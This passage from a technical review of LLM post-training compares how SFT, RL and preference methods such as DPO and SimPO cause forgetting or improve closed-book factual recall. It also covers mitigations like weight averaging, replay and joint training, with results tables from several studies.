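Chen, Razin and colleagues used the same learning rate for SFT and GRPO, yet Llama 8B dropped 28 to 38 points under SFT and less than four under GRPO, so something besides the learning rate must be involved. In their Self-SFT runs, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but left the model worse at the new task, even after ten epochs.

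One possible reason SFT forgets more than RL is that it also teaches style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simplified one-token model in which every SFT answer is correct in meaning but also has a style specific to the task. Learning that style can shift the boundary between meanings and worsen predictions learned earlier. RL avoids this in the simplified model because the reward does not favor one correct wording over another. However, preference rewards are often meant to change style, so RL on human preferences may lose some of this protection.

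### Why SimPO and DPO gave different results

SimPO and DPO both train on stored pairs, yet SimPO forgot like SFT in the chemistry experiment while DPO forgot far less than SFT in CapTrack. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | SimPO in Shenfeld and colleagues | DPO in Thede and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | none | frozen copy of the starting model |
| Preferred responses | correct answers from GPT-4o | stored preference data |
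| Rejected responses | incorrect answers from another model | stored preference data |
| Learning rate | five values, $1\times10^{-5}$ to $9\times10^{-5}$ | one fixed setting, equal to SFT's in a control run |
| Basis for comparison with SFT | equal accuracy on the new task | one pass through the data |
| Training material | chemistry questions | legal or medical data mixed with general data |

The source of the responses is a poor explanation for the conflict, because neither method trained on responses sampled from the current model. Given the control run, the learning rate doesn't explain DPO's advantage over SFT in CapTrack either. DPO also improved the models' legal scores at least as much as SFT did, so it probably didn't forget less just because it learned less from the same training effort.

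That leaves the reference model as the most likely cause. Suppose the preferred response starts with a log-probability of −150 and the rejected one with −100. DPO measures changes from these reference values, so its margin starts at 0. When the margin reaches 50, the two responses are equally likely, and DPO's update weight, with $\beta=0.1$, has fallen to about 1% of its initial value. SimPO compares the two probabilities directly, and its update weight at this point is still 73% of its maximum because its objective is to make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one.

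If the preferred response starts far ahead of the rejected one, however, SimPO barely updates the model, while DPO still does. DPO's reference model also doesn't stop the margin between the responses from growing or prevent changes on prompts outside the training data. The result therefore depends on the particular pairs, and the difference in training data could also matter. Lin and Han's comparison of losses on identical data supports the reference-model explanation, but the same doubt about learning rates applies.

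### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would train DPO and SimPO on the same pairs, starting from the same model. One set of pairs would come from other models, one from the starting model, and one from the current model, with new samples throughout training. SFT and Reward-SFT on the preferred responses would show whether the rejected responses matter. Each method would need its own sweep of learning rates, and the comparison should use runs with equal gains on the new task. The explanations then predict different results:

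| Main cause of forgetting | Result at equal gain on the new task |
|---|---|
| Distance from the original model | methods that stay closer forget less, and runs at the same distance forget equally |
| Source of the responses | fresh responses reduce forgetting with every loss |
| Loss function | DPO and Reward-SFT forget less than SimPO and SFT on the same responses |
| Learning rate | the differences mostly disappear when each method uses the lowest rate that achieves the gain |

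More than one of these results could occur together. If training on fresh responses and using a reference model both reduced forgetting, but runs that ended equally far from the starting model still forgot equally, then both methods would work by limiting that distance. To check this, researchers would need to measure KL divergence on unrelated factual questions as well as on the training prompts.

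The proposed experiment would also need to test factual recall directly. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen, Razin and colleagues used MMLU among their measures of forgetting, Lai and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, and Lin and Han relied mainly on IFEval. None of these four studies reports a closed-book recall score. Thede and colleagues included PopQA, but only as part of a broader average. The experiment could instead track individual PopQA and TriviaQA questions and grade the answers by meaning.

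## Can preference or reward training improve recall of facts the model already holds?

Reward training can improve recall, at least with online RL. In one study, rewarding correct answers raised closed-book accuracy by up to 17 points, even on facts the training questions did not cover. The gains are largest for facts the model already produced in some random samples, and part of the measured improvement comes from answers that are easier to score. Ordinary DPO has done much less, and it can lower recall when the rejected responses contain correct facts.

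### Online RL on closed-book questions

Yang and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, on closed-book questions. They prompted the models to answer with a single name or other entity, as briefly as possible and without written reasoning. Each model sampled five answers to each training question. A larger Qwen model graded the answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the researchers used GRPO to update the weights based on these rewards.

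A model could do well on the test by learning the answers in training. To prevent this, the researchers looked for test questions that resembled training questions, had a model compare each pair, and removed the test question if both asked for the same fact. This removed 310 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions.

They compared RL with SFT on the reference answers, rejection fine-tuning on fresh samples from the latest model, and DPO on pairs that preferred the reference answer to the model's most common wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in percent:

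| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4 | 30.2 | 17.0 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 30.5 | 17.8 | 4.2 |
| SFT | 23.7 | 29.5 | 22.1 | 4.0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 27.0 | 36.7 | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| Online RL | 34.1 | 46.4 | 22.3 | 3.9 |

RL was clearly the best method on Natural Questions. PPO worked about as well as GRPO, and larger Qwen models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, gained 14 to 17 points. Training on one question set also improved scores on the others, except SimpleQA.

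On PopQA, however, SFT did almost as well as RL. PopQA asks a few kinds of question, such as a person's occupation or a film's genre, about thousands of subjects. The overlap filter kept questions of the same kind about different subjects. A model could therefore improve by learning which answers are common, so some of the PopQA gain may come from better guessing.

The DPO result is also hard to interpret because DPO barely improved accuracy even on the training questions. The run may have changed the model too little to show what DPO can do.

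### Which facts came back

To see which facts RL recovered, Yang and colleagues took the test questions that the model had first got wrong under greedy decoding and grouped them by the number of correct answers in 128 samples from before RL. On Natural Questions, the results were:

| Correct answers in 128 samples before RL | Share that RL corrected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
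| 65 or more | about 84% |

Yang and colleagues also counted how many questions each model solved when one correct answer among several samples was enough. With one or two samples, the RL-trained model solved about as many questions as the original did with 16 or 32. The gap was much smaller when each model had 256 samples, so the original could usually produce the answers that RL recovered. The researchers conclude that RL mostly makes existing knowledge easier to reach and adds few new facts.

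Producing an answer once in 256 samples is weak evidence that a model holds the fact. A model guessing at random among 50 plausible names would have a 99% chance of producing the right one at least once. The improvement under greedy decoding is better evidence, because a single random guess would be right only 2% of the time. Training had not supplied the test facts, so the model must have used information already in its weights or general patterns in the answers.

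The same study tested which training questions helped most. The researchers sorted the questions by how often the model answered them correctly before RL, cut the groups to equal size and trained a separate model on each. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave about 83% of the full gain. Questions with 3 to 64 correct answers gave 70%, and those with 65 or more gave 31%. The hardest questions therefore helped most, but the 83% figure also reflects how little data the method needs.

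A model can learn from questions it never answered correctly in 128 samples, because it may still give the correct answer a small probability. An answer with a probability of 1% will be missing from 128 samples 28% of the time. Training draws 40 samples per question, five in each of eight passes, so that answer has a 33% chance of appearing. When it does appear, it is usually the only correct answer of the five, so GRPO raises its probability strongly. Easy questions change the model less, since all five answers are often correct.

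None of this helped on SimpleQA, where the three models started between 3.6% and 5.4% and changed by less than one percentage point. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models producing too few correct answers to reward. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples were very useful elsewhere, so correct answers to SimpleQA questions were probably even rarer. The models may never have learned many of these facts, in which case RL could not have improved their recall.

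The three models had been instruction-tuned before RL, so the results don't show whether RL reversed spurious forgetting from that stage or recovered facts that the pretrained models also had trouble producing.

### Recall with written reasoning

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used online RL to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA. They let the model reason in writing before it answered. They scored its answers by exact match, and also had a second model pick out the single answer in each response, then checked whether that answer contained a reference answer.

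| Question set | Exact match: before → after | Tolerant score: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 60.1 → 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points but the tolerant score rose by only 9.9, so about 17 points of the exact-match gain came from answers changing in form. The reward encouraged this change by giving 1 for an exact match and only 0.5 for an answer that contained the reference among other words. On SimpleQA, the gain in the tolerant score was not statistically significant.

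Imitating the original model's own correct reasoning raised the tolerant TriviaQA score to 63.8%, and RL added another six points beyond that. What the model learned is less clear. Its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and it often reached the correct answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one named Rudyard Kipling immediately.

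### Separating better access from new data

Gains like these could come partly from facts in the training questions. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, designed a test to rule this out. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text, to estimate the familiarity of each fact in a sample of PopQA questions. They then kept only questions that Qwen3 8B answered incorrectly in three separate attempts.

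The 731 training questions were about facts whose subject and answer never appeared close together in Dolma. For each of the 208 test questions, the subject and answer appeared together there more than 100 times, so the model had probably seen the facts in pretraining. The two sets also covered different kinds of fact. The training questions asked about directors, screenwriters, producers, authors and genres, while the test questions asked about composers, parents and capitals, among other things.

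RL on the unfamiliar facts raised accuracy on the familiar ones from 0% to 10.1% (21 questions), while SFT on the same training questions raised it to 1.0% (two questions). A larger Qwen model reached 7.1% with RL and 0.6% with SFT. The gain from RL is hard to explain by the model learning new facts or learning which answers are common for a given kind of question.

The starting score was 0% because of how the researchers chose the questions, so a fourth attempt without any training might have got a few right. The low SFT score suggests that this effect was small. The reward could also have encouraged more than recall, because it gave full credit to any response that contained an accepted answer. Responses could run to 10,000 tokens, so the model may have learned to reason for longer or to mention several possible answers. Dolma is also only a stand-in for Qwen's own pretraining data, as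 Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues acknowledge.

They also varied the training method to find out which part of RL mattered:

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | 1.0% |
| Imitating the model's own correct answers, sampled once | 2.4% |
| Imitating its own correct answers, with new samples for every batch | 9.6% |
| GRPO on responses sampled once | 3.4% |
| GRPO with new samples in every epoch | 7.7% |
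| GRPO with new samples for every update | 10.1% |

Training on fresh samples from the current model made the biggest difference, which fits the on-policy explanation of why RL forgets less. Lowering the probability of wrong answers added only half a point. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, RL beat rejection fine-tuning by seven points for Qwen on Natural Questions.

The two versions of rejection fine-tuning differed. Yang and colleagues generated new samples once per pass through the data and kept only one correct answer per question, so their version was less on-policy. The smaller test also does not rule out a real difference, since its 95% confidence interval for GRPO's advantage runs from −3.9 to 4.8 points.

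### Better recall or better-formed answers?

RL could raise a closed-book score just by teaching the model to answer in the expected format, as it partly did for GPT-OSS-20B. Medical fine-tuning by Chen, Wang and colleagues had the opposite effect, sharply lowering exact match on TriviaQA while barely changing multiple-choice accuracy on the same facts.

Grading by meaning doesn't fully solve this. Yang and colleagues compared model graders with human annotators on 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after. The annotators accepted 56 of the earlier answers and 64 of the later ones, a gain of eight. The Qwen grader accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two graders that agreed best with the annotators, the gain was nine. These figures are rough, but easier grading could account for a substantial part of the reported improvement.

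Wording can also affect which facts seem to have been hidden. Suppose a model answers "George W. Bush", "Bush" and "President Bush" 20% of the time each, and "Clinton" 40% of the time. It is right in 60% of samples, but greedy decoding gives "Clinton". RL could correct the answer just by settling on one form of Bush's name. If the grader rejects the model's usual wording of a correct answer, all 128 samples can be marked wrong, and the fact can then seem to return when the wording changes.

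Two results suggest that form isn't the whole explanation. SFT trains directly on the reference answers, so it should teach the expected form at least as well as RL, yet it raised Qwen's score on Natural Questions by only 2.3 points, compared with 12.7 for RL. Yang and colleagues also rewarded only exact matches, which should have taught the form even more directly, but Qwen reached just 25.1%. Neither comparison is conclusive, because SFT may have harmed recall while it taught the form, and exact matches may have been too rare to provide much reward.

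More guessing could explain some of the rest. When the reward is 1 or 0, a wrong answer scores no worse than declining, so a model that used to decline can score higher by always naming someone. Form and guessing probably account for a good part of the gains, but they don't easily explain why RL did so much better than SFT on facts that were not in the training data for either.

### Preference pairs ranked by factuality

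Earlier work used DPO to make longer answers more accurate. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several biographies of a person from the model, split each into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They then paired the biographies and labeled the one with the larger share of supported claims as preferred. A version without Wikipedia used the model's own confidence in each claim. Their 7-billion-parameter models had an error rate 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions.

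These scores measure the share of claims that are correct, so a model can raise its score by leaving out uncertain claims. But the Wikipedia version also increased the number of correct statements, which is closer to better recall.

In *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the effect of DPO on accuracy depended heavily on the source of the preferred responses. Before training, 39.1% of the claims in a Llama 2 model's biographies were correct. DPO on pairs of the model's own biographies, ranked by accuracy, raised this to 41.6%. DPO with preferred biographies from a version of the model that could look facts up lowered it to 23.5%, even though those biographies were more accurate. The number of wrong claims per biography rose from 22 to 35. Lin and colleagues suggest that imitating unfamiliar facts taught the model to make claims it couldn't support.

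Later methods controlled the preference pairs more carefully. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) pairs responses of similar length so that DPO is less likely to learn a preference for length. *Mask-DPO* (2025) raises the probability of only the correct sentences in the preferred response and lowers the probability of only the incorrect ones in the rejected response. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected response, including any correct facts in it.

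### Style-debiased DPO

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied a case where most rejected responses are correct. They first taught models facts through continued pretraining on synthetic text about those facts. They then built preference pairs from questions about the same material, using a reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, so that DPO would suppress the model's mistakes.

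By then, the model was often right. Suppose it is asked which team the footballer Brian Kidd played for from 1967 to 1974. The reference answer is "Manchester United F.C.", and the model names the same club in a full sentence. DPO makes that correct sentence less likely and teaches the model only that shorter answers are better. About two-thirds of the rejected responses were correct for QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, and 85% were correct for AToKE, a set of questions about facts that change over time.

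Style-debiased DPO uses another model to check each rejected response. If the response is wrong, training proceeds as usual. If it is correct, the preference is reversed and the pair gets a weight that depends on how common wrong responses are. With $m$ for the margin and $p$ for the share of pairs with a wrong rejected response, the basic loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(\beta m) & \text{if the rejected response is wrong}\\[4pt]-\dfrac{p}{1-p}\,\log\sigma(-\beta m) & \text{if it is correct}\end{cases}$$

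The weight makes the effects of style cancel. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs have a wrong rejected response, so $p=0.4$ and the weight on the 60 reversed pairs is $0.4/0.6=2/3$. The 40 ordinary pairs push the model towards the style of the reference answers with a total strength of 40, and the reversed pairs push it away with a strength of $60\times 2/3=40$. This leaves the difference between right and wrong answers for the model to learn from. Training on the 40 ordinary pairs alone would still teach style as well as facts.

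The cancellation is exact only on average, at the start of training, and if the style difference is the same in every pair. The full method also penalizes the model if a correct rejected response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Reversed pairs make the reference answers less likely, including the token that ends them. In early runs, models lost the ability to end their answers, so Yamamoto and Kawahara left that token out of the loss.

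On AToKE, ordinary DPO lowered accuracy in all three models, and the new method raised it:

| Model | Rejected responses that were correct | After continued pretraining | After ordinary DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 27% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Consistent with this explanation, DPO did little harm to Gemma, whose rejected responses were mostly wrong. But unlike the RL experiments, these results don't show better recall of unseen facts. The preference pairs covered the same facts as the test, so the preferred answers could have taught Gemma some facts that continued pretraining had not.

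Answer length may also have affected the scores, because the grader accepted any answer that contained the expected fact without contradicting it. Llama's average answer grew from 6 words to 272, and many of the longest answers repeated one or two sentences over and over. Gemma's answers stayed at about ten words, so longer answers can't explain its 23-point gain.

The improvement was smaller on QuALITY, which used closed-book multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 56.2% after continued pretraining. At the same learning rate, it peaked at 56.0% with ordinary DPO, 56.1% with DPO on only the pairs whose rejected response was wrong, and 59.2% with the new method. But across three runs of the new method, average accuracy fell from 58.6% at the best checkpoint to 56.8% at the end of training, only 0.6 points above the starting point.

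### Where the general losses arose

Continued pretraining harmed the models' other abilities far more than the preference stage did. In the QuALITY experiment, the average score on six general tests (scored from 0 to 1) fell by 0.063 during continued pretraining and by another 0.008 during style-debiased DPO.

| Test | Original model | After continued pretraining | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
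| Average of six tests | 0.658 | 0.595 | 0.587 |
| GSM8K | 0.756 | 0.531 | 0.511 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.525 | 0.444 | 0.418 |
| MMLU | 0.647 | 0.614 | 0.612 |

The most likely reason is that continued pretraining changed the model much more. It ran for about 27,400 steps at a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, while the preference stage took about 3,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. The preference stage also measured changes against a reference model and drew half its data from general preference pairs, which help preserve earlier abilities, while only about a tenth of the continued pretraining data served that purpose. Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test these factors separately, but other DPO variants caused similarly small losses, so the style weighting is probably not why the losses were small.

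GSM8K, a mathematics test, accounts for about 60% of the drop in average score during continued pretraining. None of the six tests measures closed-book recall, so the model could have lost more or fewer of its older facts than the averages suggest.

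## What do attempts to prevent forgetting show about its causes?

Methods that prevent forgetting best support two explanations: models forget more as they move further from their starting point, and they forget what later training leaves out. Averaging a model's new weights with its old ones can preserve earlier abilities, as can mixing old examples into new training. But a method can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, and most of these experiments tested reading, reasoning or multiple-choice questions rather than factual recall.

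### Averaging the old and new weights

If forgetting comes from changes to the weights, undoing part of the change should bring back part of what the model lost. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, using OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it first to follow instructions, giving weights $\theta_0$, and then to produce helpful and harmless responses, giving weights $\theta$. Most of their preference training was rejection fine-tuning, in which the model trains on the response that a reward model scores highest out of 32 for each prompt.

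As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. To reduce these losses, Lin and colleagues averaged the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

The interpolated model is the model before preference training at $\alpha=0$ and the model afterwards at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.4$, every weight keeps 40% of its change, so a weight that went from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.54. This moves the model back along a straight line towards its starting point.

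Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight change, LoRA, and distillation, which penalises differences between the old and new models' outputs. All of these reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. At the same reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than nearly every alternative. It also beat a KL penalty in PPO runs.

Averaging's advantage over other methods that limit weight change does not establish that forgetting depends on more than the size of the change. The comparison matched the methods on reward, so averaging may have reached the same reward with a smaller change.

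Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on features, which are the clues a model uses to do a task. The models before and after preference training may rely on different features. An averaged model can use both sets, which are less likely to both fail than either is to fail alone. Lin and colleagues prove, for a simplified classifier, that averaging helps more when the two tasks are similar and less when the two models already share most of their features. The lowest layers of a language model do general work that many tasks need, such as representing words, so averaging should help most there.

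They tested this by averaging only the lowest 8 of the model's 26 layers. Both the reward and the old abilities improved. If averaging had only undone some of the preference training, the reward should have fallen, so this result supports the idea of shared features. It also fits Zheng and colleagues' experiment, in which freezing the lowest layers preserved more old facts.

Giving each third of the network its own $\alpha$ worked slightly better than using one value throughout. For Zephyr 7B, a model trained with DPO, separate values raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. The common-sense score, which includes the science questions that come closest to testing factual knowledge, rose only from 66.3 to 66.6.

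Later results for averaging are mixed. Thede and colleagues found the trade-off with every merging method they tried. Harmon and colleagues concluded that merging does not yet reliably reduce forgetting. *Model Merging* (2026) describes using merging to recover lost skills as common but less systematically studied.

Even when averaging the old and trained weights recovers lost knowledge, it doesn't show whether the trained model still held that knowledge. The old weights contain it, so mixing them back in could restore a fact that preference training had erased.

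### Averaging repeatedly during training

*ORBIT* (Verma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tests averaging and includes closed-book questions, though its training did not involve preferences. It fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to predict which product an Amazon customer would review next. The model wrote products as sequences of special codes, so the task looked nothing like ordinary text. The model's TriviaQA score fell to zero, and it lost nearly all its ability on eight text benchmarks within the first 2,000 steps.

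Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights once, at the end of training, failed to give good scores on both text and recommendations at any mixing ratio. Verma and colleagues therefore averaged during training. Their method, ORBIT, tracks the share of weights whose sign has flipped since training began. Whenever that share passes a limit, such as 0.75%, ORBIT replaces the weights with the average of the current and original ones.

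The table shows results for sports products. The last column is the percentage of cases in which the model's ten suggestions included the correct product.

| Method | Average text score | Correct product in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.7 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| Penalty on weight change | 15.8 | 3.5 |
| Averaging every 2,000 steps | 30.3 | 2.2 |
| ORBIT, 0.75% limit | 29.0 | 2.6 |

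An average score of about 15 means the model has lost all its text ability, because guessing earns points on several of the tests. Both forms of repeated averaging kept much of that ability but made recommendations somewhat worse. The size of the limit also affected how much ability was kept. When Verma and colleagues measured straight-line distance instead of sign flips, the text score stayed at 35.7 with a limit of 50 but fell to 15.8 with a limit of 500.

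This supports the idea that moving far from the original weights is a cause of forgetting, but the lower learning rate may also have helped preserve the text ability. The runs with repeated averaging used a constant rate of 0.001, whereas ordinary fine-tuning peaked at 0.02. Smaller steps could have preserved some of that ability without averaging.

The TriviaQA result is also hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to write product codes could score zero without losing any facts. Multiple-choice scores fell to the level of guessing too, so the damage went beyond written answers, but that doesn't show that the facts were erased. Verma and colleagues report only the eight-test average for ORBIT, so the recovery in factual recall could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

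### Anchoring the model to its own responses

Output drift is another possible cause of forgetting. DPO compares the trained model with the reference model only on the preferred and rejected responses. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) argue in *BAPO* that this leaves other knowledge unprotected, including what the model would have written itself.

Lee and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to suit particular users. Some users preferred a style, such as concise or friendly answers, and others preferred a subject area, such as business or literature. Before training, they recorded the model's own response to each prompt, the base response, $y_b$. During DPO, the base response became less likely along with the rejected one.

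Their method, Base-Anchored Preference Optimization (BAPO), adds a penalty for this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BAPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\log\rho(y_b)\big)$$

As before, $\rho(y_b)$ is the factor by which training has multiplied the base response's probability. The penalty is zero if that response is at least as likely as it was at the start. The anchor is strong at $\lambda=5$, the setting in the main experiments. The DPO loss for a pair starts at 0.69 and can't go below zero, so if the base response's log-probability falls by 0.14, the penalty cancels the largest possible reduction in that loss.

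The negative log-likelihood term and DPO-Positive also keep a response likely, but they protect the preferred response. If the base response matters in particular, BAPO should preserve knowledge better than they do. Lee and colleagues included DPO-Positive in their comparison, which gives a partial check. These are average scores across six style preferences:

| Test | Before | DPO | DPO-Positive | BAPO |
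|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science QA | 79.8 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 81.0 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 81.9 | 81.6 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 72.0 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | 55.4 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 55.1 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 62.7 | 65.7 | 68.3 | 66.1 |

BAPO beat DPO on all five tests, but by less than three points, and DPO itself had not lost much. DPO-Positive came close to BAPO on most of the tests and did better on social sciences. It may therefore be enough to keep the probability of *some* good response high to limit forgetting. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, BAPO's advantage over DPO was at most 0.3 points.

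BAPO's clearer benefit was making knowledge scores more consistent across preference styles. On Science QA, the standard deviation across styles was 2.1 points with DPO and 0.6 with BAPO. Under DPO, the effect on knowledge tests depended heavily on the style. For example, training for concise answers lowered the humanities score much more than training for friendly ones. BAPO also ranked the preferred response first in 97.8% of held-out pairs, compared with 93.2% for DPO, so it didn't protect old knowledge by learning the new preferences less well.

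The same comparison also suggests that a reference model may not be enough to prevent forgetting. IPO uses one, as DPO does, but after IPO training on subject preferences, the model's ARC Challenge score fell from 81.9% to 19.8%. That is worse than random guessing, so the model had probably stopped answering properly rather than only forgetting some science.

Lee and colleagues call their tests closed-book, but the tests are multiple-choice and several concern common sense. BAPO also covers more responses but not more prompts, so, like the KL penalty, it doesn't directly protect facts outside the training prompts.

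### Replaying old examples

Replay, which mixes earlier material into later training, can cover those missing prompts. If models forget because later training leaves out old material, replay should help, especially with the material it covers. Mixing pretraining data into InstructGPT's fine-tuning recovered much of the lost performance, which fits the first prediction.

Lin and colleagues compared weight averaging with replay, which mixes pretraining text into preference training. They used up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Replay did better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. The largest replay set, about 400 million tokens, covered only 0.03% of the pretraining text, and they suggest that such a small sample represented some abilities poorly. A random sample that small would probably also miss most of the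 documents that mention obscure facts.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) studies online RL on a fixed set of prompts. The model's progress still changes what it trains on, because a prompt contributes nothing to GRPO's updates when its responses are all correct or all wrong.

To test whether the order of training data affects forgetting, researchers saved the successful responses from RL runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled, with the same loss and settings. They measured forgetting on each question as the gap between the model's best accuracy so far and its current accuracy. If accuracy on a question goes from 20% to 70% and then to 50%, the model has forgotten 20 points, even though it is still 30 points better than at the start.

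Training on data in its original order caused more forgetting than training on shuffled data in all six settings. For a Llama model learning to code, forgetting averaged 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling. The ordered runs had reached higher peaks, so they had further to fall, but in four settings the extra forgetting was larger than the extra gain. The ordered and shuffled runs used the same source of responses and the same loss function, so neither can explain these differences.

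Shuffling isn't possible during real RL, since it needs responses the model hasn't generated yet. Shen and colleagues instead added a small SFT term on the model's earlier correct answers, favouring prompts it had recently answered badly. The table gives results from five of their eight settings, with forgetting in percentage points and final accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Forgetting: RL | Forgetting: with replay | Accuracy: RL | Accuracy: with replay |
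|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 17.5 | 4.5 | 34.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | 9.6 | 3.4 | 23.1 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, logic puzzles | 5.7 | 2.4 | 93.4 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, coding | 9.1 | 6.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, letter-for-digit puzzles | 0.2 | 1.7 | 31.8 | 58.6 |

Replay reduced forgetting in seven of the eight settings. The exception was the letter-for-digit puzzles, where ordinary RL stopped improving early and so caused less forgetting.

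Replay also changed the effect of the learning rate. In mathematics, ordinary RL collapsed at rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ and $6\times10^{-6}$, but RL with replay kept improving at both. High learning rates therefore do not always cause collapse if the model keeps training on what it has already learned.

A KL penalty prevented forgetting less reliably than replay. In coding, where the starting model could already solve most of the problems within 64 attempts, the penalty preserved most of that ability, but it allowed more forgetting in mathematics. This makes sense because the penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, which lacks the skills it gained during RL. The starting model already has its pretrained facts, so replay's advantage might be smaller for factual recall, which Shen and colleagues did not test.

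### Training on both objectives at once

When SFT and preference training run one after the other, each stage leaves out the other's objective. If this causes forgetting, training on both objectives together should reduce it. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, examined this mathematically and then with real models.

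Fernando and colleagues treat the network's internal features as fixed and train only the final step that turns them into probabilities. The DPO and SFT losses are then both convex, so they have no false low points where training could get stuck. Even so, the researchers prove that for some datasets, running DPO and then SFT never reaches the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage lasts.

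The example in the proof has a single weight $\theta$. Its two losses simplify to

$$f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\log\big(1+e^{5+\theta/2}\big),\qquad f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

DPO pushes $\theta$ down and SFT pushes it up. If the two losses count equally, their average is lowest at $\theta=-5$, where it is 2.58. Training starts at $\theta=0$, and a long DPO stage takes $\theta$ far below −5. SFT then starts far from where its own loss is low, so its updates are large. If it runs for as many steps as DPO did, it brings $\theta$ back to 0 or higher. The average loss is 2.85 at $\theta=0$ and keeps rising as $\theta$ increases.

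The proof shows that such datasets exist, but not that they are common. Fernando and colleagues built the example so that the two objectives conflict. They also put SFT second, whereas it usually comes first.

The main proposed remedy, ALRIGHT, randomly chooses between a DPO and an SFT update at each step. If it chooses DPO with probability $\lambda$, the updates on average reduce $\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}$. In the convex setting, the gap to the best compromise after $T$ steps shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. A second version, MAXRIGHT, updates the model on whichever objective currently has the larger weighted gap from its own best value.

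They tested both on Llama 3 8B with three balances between SFT and DPO:

| Method | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 72.7 to 73.2 | 57.2 to 65.6 |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7 to 75.5 | 85.8 to 88.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 to 74.2 | 83.8 to 86.6 |

Joint training greatly raised the share of responses a judge model preferred, but it changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by only −0.8 to +2.8 points compared with sequential training at the same balance. So a model can lose much of what it learned in one fine-tuning stage during the next without losing a similar amount of what it learned in pretraining.

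### When one preference replaces another

A later stage of preference training doesn't always weaken the preference learned in an earlier one. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one preference and then on another. They tested four pairs of preferences, each in both orders. After each stage, they measured the margin on held-out preference pairs, always relative to the original model.

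In one dataset, training for harmlessness cut the earlier margin for helpfulness by 68.8%. In another, training for honesty raised the earlier margin for following instructions from 8.2 to 15.1, because the same responses tended to do well on both.

The averages also hid differences between examples. In the case with the 68.8% fall, a separate measure based on average log-probability per token still improved for 39.3% of pairs. The largest losses were among the pairs on which the model had been most confident. When honesty training followed instruction training, the highest-confidence pairs gained the most.

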